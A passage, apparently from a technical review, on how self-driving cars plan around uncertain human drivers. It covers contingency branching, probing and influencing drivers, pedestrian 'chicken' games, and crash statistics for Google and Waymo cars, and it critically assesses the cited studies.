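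0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1 seconds

A car that always waits for the road to clear loses 8 seconds. Creeping reduces the expected delay to 5.9 seconds at the original 30 per cent chance of a turn. The expected saving is 7 seconds multiplied by the probability of a turn. If creeping causes discomfort equivalent to 0.2 seconds of delay, creeping is still worthwhile whenever that probability is above 3 per cent.

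The ego vehicle must still be able to stop. It starts with 3.5 metres of junction in front of it and covers 1.5 metres in the first second while reaching 3 metres per second. Braking from that speed at 4 metres per second squared takes another 3² / (2 × 4), or about 1.1 metres, so it stops with about 0.9 metres to spare.

It is optimistic to assume that the ego vehicle can learn the driver's intention in one second. In the earlier belief calculation, only 60 per cent of turning drivers slowed noticeably in that time. If the ego vehicle has to wait the full 8 seconds for the other 40 per cent, the expected delay rises from 3.1 to 5.1 seconds. Even when the driver slows, the chance of a turn rises only from 70 to 97 per cent, which is not enough to commit if the other car is close and fast.

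### When to branch

The branching time is the moment when the continuations separate. If it is zero, the plan has no shared segment, and if it is at the end of the plan, there is only a single path, which must be safe for every intention the other driver might have. QMDP, the fast approximation described earlier, in effect assumes a branching time of one step.

The car should wait to branch until the other driver's intention is clear, but it must branch while it can still follow every continuation. If it keeps creeping at 3 metres per second, then after about 1.3 seconds it can no longer stop before the oncoming lane. At 1 metre per second, it could creep for more than three seconds before reaching that point. Creeping slowly gives the car longer to watch the other driver, but it takes longer to get clear once it goes.

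*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan et al., 2021) tested the effect of branching too early. In its simulations, a self-driving car turned left at a junction without signals while an oncoming car either went straight or turned left. The self-driving car updated its belief about the other driver about 11 times a second.

To choose a safe branching time, they calculated the longest the self-driving car could take to become 90 per cent sure of the driver's intention. They treated the driver's movements as raising or lowering the self-driving car's confidence, and searched for the movements that would keep it unsure for longest. They excluded movements too unlikely for a driver with that intention, because otherwise a driver could hide it indefinitely.

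They compared this with two other plans. One guarded against both behaviours throughout, and the other branched after 0.33 seconds, which allows only about three observations. In the table, a negative distance between the cars means they overlapped.

| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to the goal | Closest distance between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
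| Branches after 0.33 s | Favours the true intention | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| | Undecided | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| | Favours the wrong intention | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the worst-case time | Favours the true intention | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| | Undecided | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| | Favours the wrong intention | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

Branching too early was dangerous unless the car's initial guess about the other driver was right. When the car started undecided, branching too early gained less than a metre over guarding against both possible intentions, while branching at the worst-case time roughly halved the remaining distance.

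The average distances alone make the safety evidence look stronger than it is. The closest distances had standard deviations of about 0.8 metres at the worst-case branching time, so there could have been some collisions even with an average clearance of 0.55 metres, and the results table gives no collision rate. The researchers chose 0.33 seconds to show the effect of an uninformed choice, so that value is not a fair test of other ways to choose a branching time.

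*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates the latest possible branching time. For each predicted behaviour, the planner finds a corridor of road that the car could safely use, then finds the last moment at which the car could still continue into any of them. The car can delay its choice until then, but the driver's intention may still be unclear.

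*MARC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates the self-driving car's path in each scenario and branches the plan at the latest moment when those paths are still close together. The car loses little by waiting until then, because until that point it would have driven much the same way in every scenario.

Adjusting the branching time continuously may not be worthwhile. Mustafa and colleagues simulated a T-junction where two other cars had unknown intentions. With a fixed branching time of 2.4 seconds, the self-driving car covered 91.3 metres, compared with 91.7 metres if it knew in advance when the intentions would become clear. Two methods that adjusted the time covered 89.9 and 88.8 metres, with slightly less risk. They also tried every branching time from 0.2 to 5 seconds at this junction, so 2.4 seconds may suit it unusually well. At 2 seconds or less, the planner sometimes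 could not find a path within its risk limit.

### How much time branching saves

Mustafa and colleagues also simulated a left turn through an intersection where several other cars might yield or take priority. They made 100 runs with each planner, and the distances below cover about five seconds of driving.

| Planner | Distance covered | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| One path, safe for every behaviour | 29.2 m | 0% |
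| Contingency plan, without belief updates | 37.7 m | 0% |
| Contingency plan, with belief updates | 40.7 m | 0% |
| One path, for the likeliest behaviour | 42.3 m | 3.47% |

The full contingency planner covered 11.5 metres more than the cautious single-path planner, or about 1.4 seconds of driving at its average speed. Both planners updated their beliefs about the drivers and replanned, so better information does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that branching itself can recover time. The evidence about safety is much weaker, because 100 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

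The saving came with a less comfortable ride, since a car that delays its decision to brake has to brake harder if it needs to yield. At the T-junction, the contingency planner's peak acceleration averaged 2.9 metres per second squared, against 1.2 for the single-path planner, and its closest distance to another car was 1.6 metres instead of 2.1.

### How much weight to give the bad branches

*Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) lets the plan branch more than once. Model predictive control (MPC) means planning several seconds ahead, carrying out the first action and then planning again. In a simulated overtaking task, the other driver could keep the same speed, slow down or change lane, and could choose again later in the plan. A planner that needed one path safe for all three choices stayed behind the other car,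 while Branch MPC overtook it.

The planner's caution setting is based on CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes. In the left-turn example with a 70 per cent chance of turning, an ordinary average gives the 8-second outcome a weight of 0.3. If the planner averages only the worst half of outcomes, that weight rises to 0.6 and the delay from creeping counts as 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 seconds. If it averages only the worst 30 per cent, the delay counts as the full 8 seconds, so creeping no longer appears to save time.

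The overtaking simulation showed the same effect. The car overtook when the planner averaged the worst 90 per cent of outcomes but stayed behind when it averaged the worst 10 per cent. A contingency plan can therefore be as slow as a worst-case plan if engineers set it to be cautious enough. Li and colleagues apply the extra weight only to the safety part of the planner's objective, so a more cautious setting does not also exaggerate the penalty for delay.

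In a later comparison over 30 starting positions, Mustafa and colleagues found that their planner overtook in 3.8 seconds on average and Branch MPC in 4.7, with no collisions for either. Their planner took 4.5 seconds without belief updates, so most of its advantage probably comes from learning about the driver from past movements, which Branch MPC does not do. They suggest that Branch MPC overreacts to unlikely branches because it minimizes the average cost over all branches, but their own planner also weights its branches by probability.

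### Learning how hard a driver accelerates and swerves

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* combines a contingency plan with reachable sets that the planner learns while driving. The plan covers four seconds and has two continuations, which share the first 0.4 seconds. One assumes that other cars will keep their present velocity, and the other avoids everywhere they could go, so the continuations do not represent two different intentions.

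The planner works out where another car could go from the accelerations its driver has used, both along the road and sideways. It fits the smallest ellipse that contains these accelerations and assumes that future ones will stay inside it. If the driver brakes or swerves harder than the ellipse allows, the planner enlarges it. An erratic driver's car therefore soon has a larger reachable set (the places it could go) than a steady driver's.

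The main test used a scene from NGSIM, a collection of recorded traffic. In the scene, a motorway driver changes lane, pauses and then suddenly cuts across again. Each planner ran 33 times with different starting gaps.

| Planner | Collisions | Closest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-RHC, assumes constant velocity | 18% | 0.35 m | 20.2 m/s |
| Branching, assumes constant velocity in both branches | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
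| Branching, with learned reachable sets | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |
| Branching, with fixed worst-case sets | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| No branching, with learned reachable sets | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |

In just under 12 seconds, the full method travelled 42 metres further than the fixed worst-case version, a gain of about two seconds. The two planners differ only in their reachable sets, so learning accounts for the gain. The planner without branches was slower still, which suggests that branching also matters, but that planner used different optimisation software too.

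With only 33 runs of one scene, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. The safety guarantee also holds only while a driver's accelerations stay inside the learned ellipse. The researchers deliberately made the initial ellipse very small, allowing 0.2 metres per second squared along the road and 0.1 sideways. If a driver who has been steady suddenly swerves hard, the guarantee fails just when it is needed, and the planner has to adapt in time.

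The method can enlarge the ellipse but not shrink it. If engineers started with an ellipse that included the hardest possible braking and swerving, the car would drive like the slow worst-case version in the table, even if the human driver turned out to be steady.

The car's behavior also depends on when the plan branches. At a simulated junction where an oncoming car suddenly turned across its path, the self-driving car drove assertively when its plan branched within 0.8 seconds. When the plan branched at 1.6 seconds or later, it usually slowed down until the other driver's intention was clear.

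### If the intention never becomes clear

An oncoming driver may hesitate in the junction, waiting to see what the ego vehicle does. The plan therefore needs another continuation, in which the ego vehicle stops at the edge of the lane and keeps waiting. Replanning can hide the lack of this continuation. If every new plan assumes that the driver's intention will be clear in another second, the ego vehicle can keep creeping forward until it has no room left, without ever saving the expected time.

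The planner could instead assume the more likely behaviour once its probability passes a threshold. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives 95 per cent as an example. By the earlier crash-risk calculation, 95 per cent is far too low when the oncoming car is close and fast, but it can be enough when that car is far away and could easily stop.

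Drivers can also change their minds. After the plan branches, it protects the ego vehicle against only one behaviour, and the vehicle may be unable to switch to the other branch once it is in the oncoming lane.

### If a behaviour is missing

Zheng and colleagues point out that a contingency plan enforces safety only for the behaviours in its branches. The oncoming driver might do something else, such as make a U-turn or stop in the middle of the junction to let a passenger out. The planner then has to detect that none of its branches fits before it can respond.

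Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how quickly a robot could detect that its model of a pedestrian was wrong. In their simulation of a bookshop, the model predicted that the pedestrian would walk to the door. Even if the pedestrian's movements made the error as obvious as possible, the robot needed 0.9 to 2.7 seconds to detect it with 90 per cent confidence. Detection took longest when shelves left the pedestrian few ways to move, because the same first steps could lead to the door or somewhere else. These times would be different for a car, but an oncoming car at 13 metres per second would travel 12 to 35 metres in 0.9 to 2.7 seconds.

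Missing behaviours include those of cars the planner cannot see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies contingency planning to hidden road users. Zheng and colleagues describe another 2026 planner, by Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, that keeps a safe braking plan ready in case a hidden car appears, without assuming in its main plan that one is always there.

A broad emergency plan can cover behaviours that were not listed in advance. Li and colleagues include fallback manoeuvres, such as pulling over or braking hard, that account for everywhere the surrounding cars could go. Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a branching planner with a separate safety filter. Both approaches still need limits on what other drivers can do, and wide limits would reduce how far the ego vehicle could creep.

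### The cost of many branches

The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of cars. If each of five cars might do either of two things, there are 32 combinations, and if each can choose again later in the plan, there are 1,024. Chen and colleagues solved their overtaking problem in under 100 milliseconds, but with only one other car and nine possible endings. With four such cars there would be 6,561 endings. Mustafa and colleagues needed 135 milliseconds with one other car and 204 with three. Both times are too slow for a planner that runs ten times a second, although they expect parallel computing to reduce them.

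Zheng and colleagues report that some recent planners run in tens of milliseconds because they split the problem into parts that a computer can solve in parallel. They warn that this works only if the tree of possible futures stays small enough. Li and colleagues limit the tree's size by simulating what would happen if nearby drivers did not cooperate and keeping only the scenarios that could become dangerous.

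*CoPlanner* (2025) uses a neural network to generate a sample of futures instead of listing every combination. For each candidate first segment, it samples several longer continuations and looks for a plan that works across them. Zheng and colleagues criticize it for giving every sampled future equal weight, which could make the car slow down for something very unlikely. Sampling saves computing time, but it can also leave out a rare behaviour, so the planner may miss a future in which a crash happens.

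## Planning for how the other driver will respond

Most of the planners described so far predict where the oncoming car will go, then keep the ego vehicle out of its way. A response-aware planner also predicts how the other driver would respond to each action the ego vehicle could take. This can save time when traffic has no usable gaps, because some drivers will make room for a car that starts to move.

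In the left-turn example, suppose the oncoming car is 45 metres away and going straight on at 13 metres per second. It will arrive in 3.5 seconds, but the ego vehicle needs four seconds to get clear. A planner that treats this forecast as fixed has to wait. If the ego vehicle went anyway, an attentive driver could let it through by braking gently, at about 1.6 metres per second squared after a one-second reaction, and would lose about a second.

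| Ego vehicle | If the driver keeps the same speed | If the driver brakes gently | Driver's best choice | Ego vehicle's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Driver loses nothing | Driver loses 1 second | Keep the same speed | 8 seconds |
| Goes | Crash | Driver loses 1 second | Brake | None |

If the other driver always makes the best choice, the ego vehicle saves eight seconds by going. But this forces the other driver, who has priority, to brake, and the ego vehicle crashes if that driver is looking at a phone.

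### Treating the driver as a follower

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner on this reasoning. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x is the positions and speeds of both cars, u_R is the self-driving car's planned actions over the next few moments, and u_H is the human driver's. R_R and R_H are the car's and the driver's total rewards. In the first line, the driver takes the car's plan as given and picks the best response to it. In the second, the car picks the plan that gives it the highest reward, given the driver's response. It carries out the first action and then plans again.

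Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. In a full game, the driver would also try to influence the car. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) argues against modelling people that way because the full game takes too long to solve, it usually has many solutions with no way to tell which one a person has in mind, and people do not reason like this in everyday tasks.

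A drawback of the simpler model is that it assumes the other driver knows the car's next actions in advance. This may be roughly true over a second or two, when anyone can see where a car is heading. But a real driver needs time to notice the car and decide what to do.

The planner improves its plan in small steps, so it has to know how the driver's best response shifts when the plan changes slightly. Solving the driver's problem again for each small change would be slow. At the best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero, and differentiating that condition gives the shift directly:

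change in u_H* per unit change in u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose the driver's reward is −b² − (b − m)², where b is how hard they brake and m is how many metres the ego vehicle has edged out. The first term penalises the discomfort of braking, and the second penalises braking too little or too much for the situation. The formula gives ½, so the driver brakes half a metre per second squared harder for each extra metre the ego vehicle edges out.

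### Learning what a driver wants

To predict the best response, the planner needs to know the driver's reward. Sadigh and colleagues estimated it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what people do to what they seem to want. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum:

R_H = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

Each φ (phi) measures one feature of the driving, such as speed, distance from the centre of the lane or closeness to another car. Each weight w sets how much the driver cares about that feature. The researchers assumed that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R_H), so drivers usually, but not always, choose well. They then looked for the weights that made the recorded driving most likely.

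For example, suppose drivers could either brake or keep their speed when a car merged ahead of them, and 88 out of 100 braked. The weights that fit best would make the reward for braking 2 higher than the reward for keeping speed, because e² / (1 + e²) is about 0.88.

The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among cars that followed fixed routes. That is enough to test the method, but a planner using these weights would predict that everyone drives like that person.

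### Making people slow down, move over or go first

In simulations by Sadigh and colleagues, a car using this planner merged in front of a human driver because it predicted that the driver would brake. A car whose planner treated the driver as a moving obstacle merged behind. The first car also straddled two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at a four-way stop so that the other driver would go first. These manoeuvres emerged from the optimization without the researchers programming them.

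Ten licensed drivers then tried it in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers compared a car rewarded only for its own speed and safety with one also rewarded for a particular effect on the human driver. The second car slowed people down (F(1,160) = 228.5), moved them left or right as intended (F(2,227) = 55.6), and got more of them to cross a junction first (χ² = 106.4). All three results had p-values below 0.0001, but they come from repeated runs by the same ten people, which makes them weaker evidence about drivers in general. The drivers' responses matched the predictions only roughly.

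The study provides good evidence that a car can change how people drive, but only weak evidence that it can save time. The researchers measured the effects they had rewarded the car for producing, and letting someone else cross first does not save the car time. A later summary in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) calls such actions "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". However, a simulator is a poor test of safety because nobody can get hurt in it.

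### Acting to learn about the driver

Some drivers will brake for a merging car and others won't, so the planner also needs to know which kind it has met. It can watch and update its belief, as in the earlier belief calculations, or it can do something that makes the two kinds of driver behave differently. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, call the second approach active information gathering. Their planner maximizes

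(uncertainty before − expected uncertainty after) + λ × progress and safety

where the uncertainty is the entropy of the belief, the sum of −p × log(p) over the possible kinds of driver. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 bit when an attentive and a distracted driver are equally likely, and zero when the planner is certain.

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left and estimates a 50 per cent chance that the oncoming driver is attentive rather than distracted. If it stays still, both kinds of driver carry on in the same way, so the estimate doesn't change. Suppose that when it inches forward, 80 per cent of attentive drivers slow down, but only 10 per cent of distracted ones do. The estimate then rises to 89 per cent if the driver slows and falls to 18 per cent if they don't. On average, uncertainty about the driver, measured as entropy, falls from 1 bit to 0.6.

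The researchers tested three such probes: nudging into a driver's lane on a motorway, braking in front of a driver, and inching into a junction. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state than a car that only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers. Averaged across probing and watching, the estimated chance that a driver was attentive was 66 per cent for attentive drivers and 34 per cent for distracted ones. A car would need to be far more certain than that before crossing someone's path.

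The probing car also backed off when it detected a distracted driver, by returning to its own lane, braking less, or reversing out of the junction. The safety term in its objective produced this behaviour, which matters because probes such as braking in front of another car are riskiest when the other driver is distracted, for example by a phone game.

The 2016 experiment measured the quality of the car's estimate, but a better estimate is useful only if it helps the car drive better. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two earlier papers and analyzed how probing affects the car's own reward. They report that probing improved both efficiency and the estimate. They also extended probing from driving style to drivers' intentions, which are closer to what the ego vehicle must learn at a left turn.

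### Probing with a limit on risk

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, from February 2026, adds a limit on risk to this kind of planner. Covariance steering means choosing actions that control both a vehicle's expected position and speed and how much these might vary. The planner maintains a belief about whether the other driver is cooperative, neutral or aggressive, and about how they would act on that disposition. For example, a driver who intends to yield might slow gradually or brake suddenly. The planner favours actions that will reduce the uncertainty (entropy) in this belief and steer the interaction towards a cooperative outcome, as long as the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR) stays below a limit.

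The researchers simulated 500 lane merges and 500 crossings of a junction without signals for each planner.

| Planner | Successful merges | Time to merge | Successful crossings | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance steering with probing | 96% | 2.03 s | 94% | 4.14 s |
| CC-MPC, limits risk without probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 84% | 5.78 s |
| AP-MP, probes to tell forecasts apart | 92% | 5.25 s | 88% | 6.80 s |
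| AP-IH, probes and then influences | 82% | 6.80 s | 78% | 8.02 s |

The new planner was by far the fastest, but probing alone cannot explain its speed, because both older probing planners were slower than the planner that did not probe. The new planner also merged with smaller gaps, averaging 7.6 metres compared with 9.8 metres for CC-MPC. The researchers describe this as deliberate.

This test was easier than driving on a real road because the simulated drivers followed a fixed rule and reacted predictably to probes, so a nudge always produced an informative response. Even so, the planner sometimes crashed in dense, fast traffic, where it had little room to probe and it misjudged aggressive drivers.

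At the junction, where neither car had priority, the ego vehicle's small movements made the other driver believe that it was committed to going first, and that driver yielded. By then the ego vehicle was changing the driver's intentions as well as learning them, and changing them needs a separate justification.

### When to stop probing

A car that keeps testing a driver it already understands wastes time. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, published in November, make the planner lose interest as it learns. They describe the driver by a single hidden trait, roughly how aggressive they are, and define the planner's clarity about it as

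β = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimated trait)

A variance of 1 gives a clarity of 0.5, and reducing the variance to 0.25 raises it to 0.8. The planner incurs a penalty proportional to 1 − β, so the benefit of another probe shrinks as clarity rises. The researchers proved that seeking information raises a plan's cost by at most this penalty at the current clarity, plus any error from the optimization software.

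The safety margin also depends on how certain the ego vehicle is about the other driver. In the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, the average clearance must be at least a fixed minimum plus κ (kappa) times the variance. If κ were 2 metres, the extra margin would shrink from 2 metres to half a metre as the variance fell from 1 to 0.25. The ego vehicle would therefore start cautiously and go once it had learned what the other driver is like.

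To find out which parts of the planner mattered, the researchers removed some of them and made 2,880 simulated runs.

| Version | Successful runs | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probes, without the adjustable margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Full planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

The full planner, which both probes and adjusts the margin, was quicker and safer than probing alone. Compared with the fixed margin, it saved 2.3 seconds per run but had four more collisions per 1,000 runs, which is about ten minutes saved for each extra collision. In the earlier calculation, a car that accepted the highest worthwhile risk saved 50,000 hours for each crash. The simulations were deliberately difficult, but saving ten minutes per extra collision is still very far from acceptable on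 a road.

In a separate comparison with other planners, the full planner had the fewest collisions, at 1.2 per cent of 500 merges and 1.4 per cent of 500 crossings. D-MPPI, an earlier planner that also takes into account what its actions will reveal, had 1.4 and 1.6 per cent. The difference is one collision in each scenario, which could easily be chance, and D-MPPI was quicker by about half a second when merging and a full second when crossing. An adapted version of the 2018 planner collided more often, in 3.0 per cent of merges and 3.2 per cent of crossings.

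The new planner is also currently too slow to use in a car. It took 0.32 seconds to solve a merge and 0.65 seconds to solve a crossing, while the simulation moved in steps of 0.1 seconds. Every test involved only one other vehicle, whose driver's character did not change.

Both 2026 planners reward the car for reducing uncertainty even when the new information would not change what the car does. Chen and colleagues' expected planning gain would avoid this.

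### Generating everyone's path together

Another approach generates the paths of the car and everyone around it together, without a separate model of how people respond. *JPPD* (Wu and Yu, 2026) does this for small robots that share space with pedestrians. It uses a method related to diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic sample through a series of small corrections. The network starts with random paths for the robot and up to 12 pedestrians, then corrects them all together in 10 to 20 steps. At each step, the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths can affect each other.

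In one sample, the robot might yield while a pedestrian carries on, and in another, the robot might go first while the pedestrian slows down. The planner scores each sample on progress, length, sharp turns, collision risk and how uncertain the other people's paths are. The robot then drives the first part of the best sample. Like Trautman's cooperative planner in the cafeteria, this planner considers combinations of paths, but it learns them from examples instead of using a formula for how people keep apart.

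The researchers compared the planner with one that forecasts first and then plans, using 1,000 simulated episodes with narrow corridors, blind corners and open plazas. They also tested a version in which influence went in only one direction.

| Planner | Collisions | Near misses per 100 episodes | Hard braking per 100 episodes | Blockage time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, then plans | 2.4% | 14.8 | 6.8 | 2.31 s |
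| Joint, one-way influence | 1.9% | 12.6 | 5.3 | 2.04 s |
| Joint, two-way influence | 0.9% | 7.2 | 2.6 | 1.24 s |

Modelling two-way influence reduced both danger and lost time, which few changes to a planner do, but it did not make the robot safe by itself. The network also has a safety term that pushes paths away from places where people are likely to be. In a second set of simulations, removing that term raised the collision rate to 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for the planner that forecasts first.

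On a real robot, the planner reached its goal in 191 of 200 trials and had three collisions. Two of the collisions happened in the hardest setting, which had four moving obstacles and a success rate of 45 out of 50 trials. Wu and Yu limit their claims to speeds of about 1.5 metres per second and acknowledge that the model would need to include lanes, rights of way and intentions for driving in city traffic.

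Joint generation could also confuse cause and effect. Human drivers often pull out because somebody has already started to slow down for them. A network trained on recordings could learn that the two actions go together without learning which came first. It would then generate futures in which an oncoming driver brakes because the ego vehicle pulls out, and a planner that picks the best-scoring future would favour them. Two-way influence in the network does not solve this, because the network can learn the same mistaken connection in both directions.

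### When the driver does not make room

The main danger of all these methods is that the ego vehicle may rely on a response that does not come. In the opening example, going saves the ego vehicle eight seconds, which by the earlier cost calculation justifies a crash risk of at most about 1 in 22 million. If one driver in 1,000 fails to notice the ego vehicle in time, and a tenth of those failures end in a crash, the risk is 1 in 10,000, more than 2,000 times that limit.

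No realistic model of human drivers is accurate enough to close that gap. Drivers get distracted, misjudge speeds and sometimes accelerate out of annoyance. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the driver might be wrong, and that probing could make a defensive driver more aggressive. The planner also predicts that the driver will choose the best response, although the method for learning the driver's reward assumes that people often do something else.

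Relying on the other driver to respond is much easier to justify when the ego vehicle can still change its plan, so response-aware planning works best inside a contingency plan. The ego vehicle can creep forward to encourage the driver to make room, and enter the lane only after the driver has slowed down enough.

The proposed safeguards are mostly weaker than this. The first probing planner weighs safety against information, so a large enough gain in knowledge could justify some danger. The February planner limits the worst outcomes but calculates them from its own model of the driver. The November planner penalizes violations of its safety condition but does not rule them out. Wu and Yu say that their safety term provides no guarantee, and recommend a separate filter that can reject the planner's choice.

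Probing also imposes risk on people who never agreed to take part. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people would accept being probed, and say that people might not always react well. Human drivers probe each other all the time, which is a fair defence of edging forward at a junction, where others expect it, but a poor defence of braking on a motorway to test the driver behind. That driver gains nothing from the test, may have passengers, and could be hit by a third car whose driver the planner did not account for.

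Engineers can address part of the unfairness by adding the other driver's lost time and discomfort to the total that the car's planner minimizes. In the opening example, going saves the car eight seconds and delays the other driver by one, so counting that second in full would still leave a benefit of seven seconds and hardly change the decision. A limit on how hard the car may force a driver with priority to brake would protect that driver better.

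### The game of chicken

Response-aware planning assumes that the car can influence people, but people who know that a self-driving car will always yield can step or drive in front of it whenever they like. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2016) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does.

The table uses invented costs in seconds for a pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing together.

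| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car 5 | Pedestrian 1,000,000, car 1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 5, car 5 | Pedestrian 5, car 0 |

If p is the chance that the car keeps going, the pedestrian loses 1,000,000 × p seconds on average by crossing and 5 seconds by waiting. Crossing is worthwhile only if p is below 1 in 200,000. Few people would trust an unknown human driver that much, so pedestrians wait. If they believe a car will always stop, p is close to zero and they can always go first.

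Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity around such cars. This might make cities better for walking, but it would also make self-driving cars slow in busy areas and put people off using them. Pedestrians would gain some of the time that passengers lose, which people who think cars have too much priority in cities may welcome. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) raises the same worry about both pedestrians and human drivers, and suggests that cities could need new traffic rules.

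One proposed solution is for the car not to yield every time. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with a real vehicle and a model called Sequential Chicken. The model divides the approach to the crossing point into small boxes and short turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian each choose to move one box (slow) or two (fast). The model works backwards from the crossing point to find how often each should slow down. The probability of yielding rises as they get closer but never reaches 100%, so a small risk of collision remains.

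In the experiment, 27 people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a person on board could cut the power. The pedestrians had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by about the same proportion as the vehicle. They became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicted. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts and the vehicle won 43 per cent.

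That near balance is not evidence that the strategy stops exploitation. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost, which pushes the results towards an even split. The experimenter also did not compare the strategy with always yielding.

Three incidents suggest more directly that people take more chances when they believe they can't get hurt, as Millard-Ball's argument predicts. In each, the person on board had to make an emergency stop, and the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing that person. All three pedestrians said they would have been less aggressive without this protection. This is limited evidence, since there were only three incidents, all at a crawling pace. The behaviour of the pedestrians as a group also fitted a crash cost of only 3 seconds,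 whereas Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. The low figure may also include the discomfort of a near miss.

The threat of a collision is hard to justify at road speeds. For it to work, the car must sometimes keep going when a person might be in its path, and a company could hardly defend that choice after somebody died. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close could replace it. That may be tolerable for a delivery robot at walking pace, but a car passing close to people at 13 metres per second has little room for error.

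A car could instead slow down late while keeping enough distance to stop, so that people are unsure what it will do. This no longer works once they learn that it always stops. The same learning also undermines a response-aware planner, because engineers fit its model to people who are still wary of the car, and the model will predict too much yielding once people are less wary. The smaller gaps that drivers left when cutting in front of Waymo's cars may be an early sign of such learning. If so, engineers will have to keep measuring how people respond.

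## What caution has cost on public roads

Self-driving cars on public roads have stopped unnecessarily, held up traffic and been in many rear-end collisions. Uncertainty about human drivers explains only part of this. Some cars stopped for objects beside the road, and others stopped to wait for a remote worker to answer a question.

### Google's cars in 2015

By 2015, Google's self-driving cars had been in 16 accidents, and in 12 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the Google car. TechSpot reported that the Google cars were not at fault in any of the 16, but tended to plan for the worst and brake when they might not need to. Chris Urmson, who led the project, wanted the cars to drive more like people.

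His engineers had already changed two of the cars' behaviors. The cars made such wide turns that they confused other drivers, so the engineers tightened the turns. A car would also stop indefinitely behind a parked car that partly blocked the road, so the engineers let it cross the double yellow line when conditions allowed. Neither problem came from uncertainty about what a driver would do. That uncertainty may well have caused the unnecessary braking, but TechSpot doesn't say what the cars were braking for.

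It's also unclear whether braking caused the 12 rear-end collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes a 2017 analysis by Favarò and colleagues of California's early crash reports. In most of those crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind, usually while the automated car was stopped or nearly stopped. A car waiting at a red light can be hit that way whoever is driving. California also required companies to report any damage, however slight, while human drivers often don't report minor collisions, so there was no comparable figure for human drivers.

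### Why a high share of rear-end crashes proves little

Rear-end crashes make up a larger share of the total whenever a car gets better at avoiding other kinds of crash. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) give the rate of rear-end crashes separately from their share. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and kept the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

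The researchers then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that time. The comparison left out freeways, which driverless Waymos did not yet use. The rear-end figures below cover two-vehicle crashes.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Hit from behind, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
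| Hit the vehicle in front, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Hit from behind, as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |

Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than cars with human drivers. These crashes still made up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's total, because other crashes fell even more. A reader who saw only the last row could easily conclude that Waymo's cars provoke rear-end crashes.

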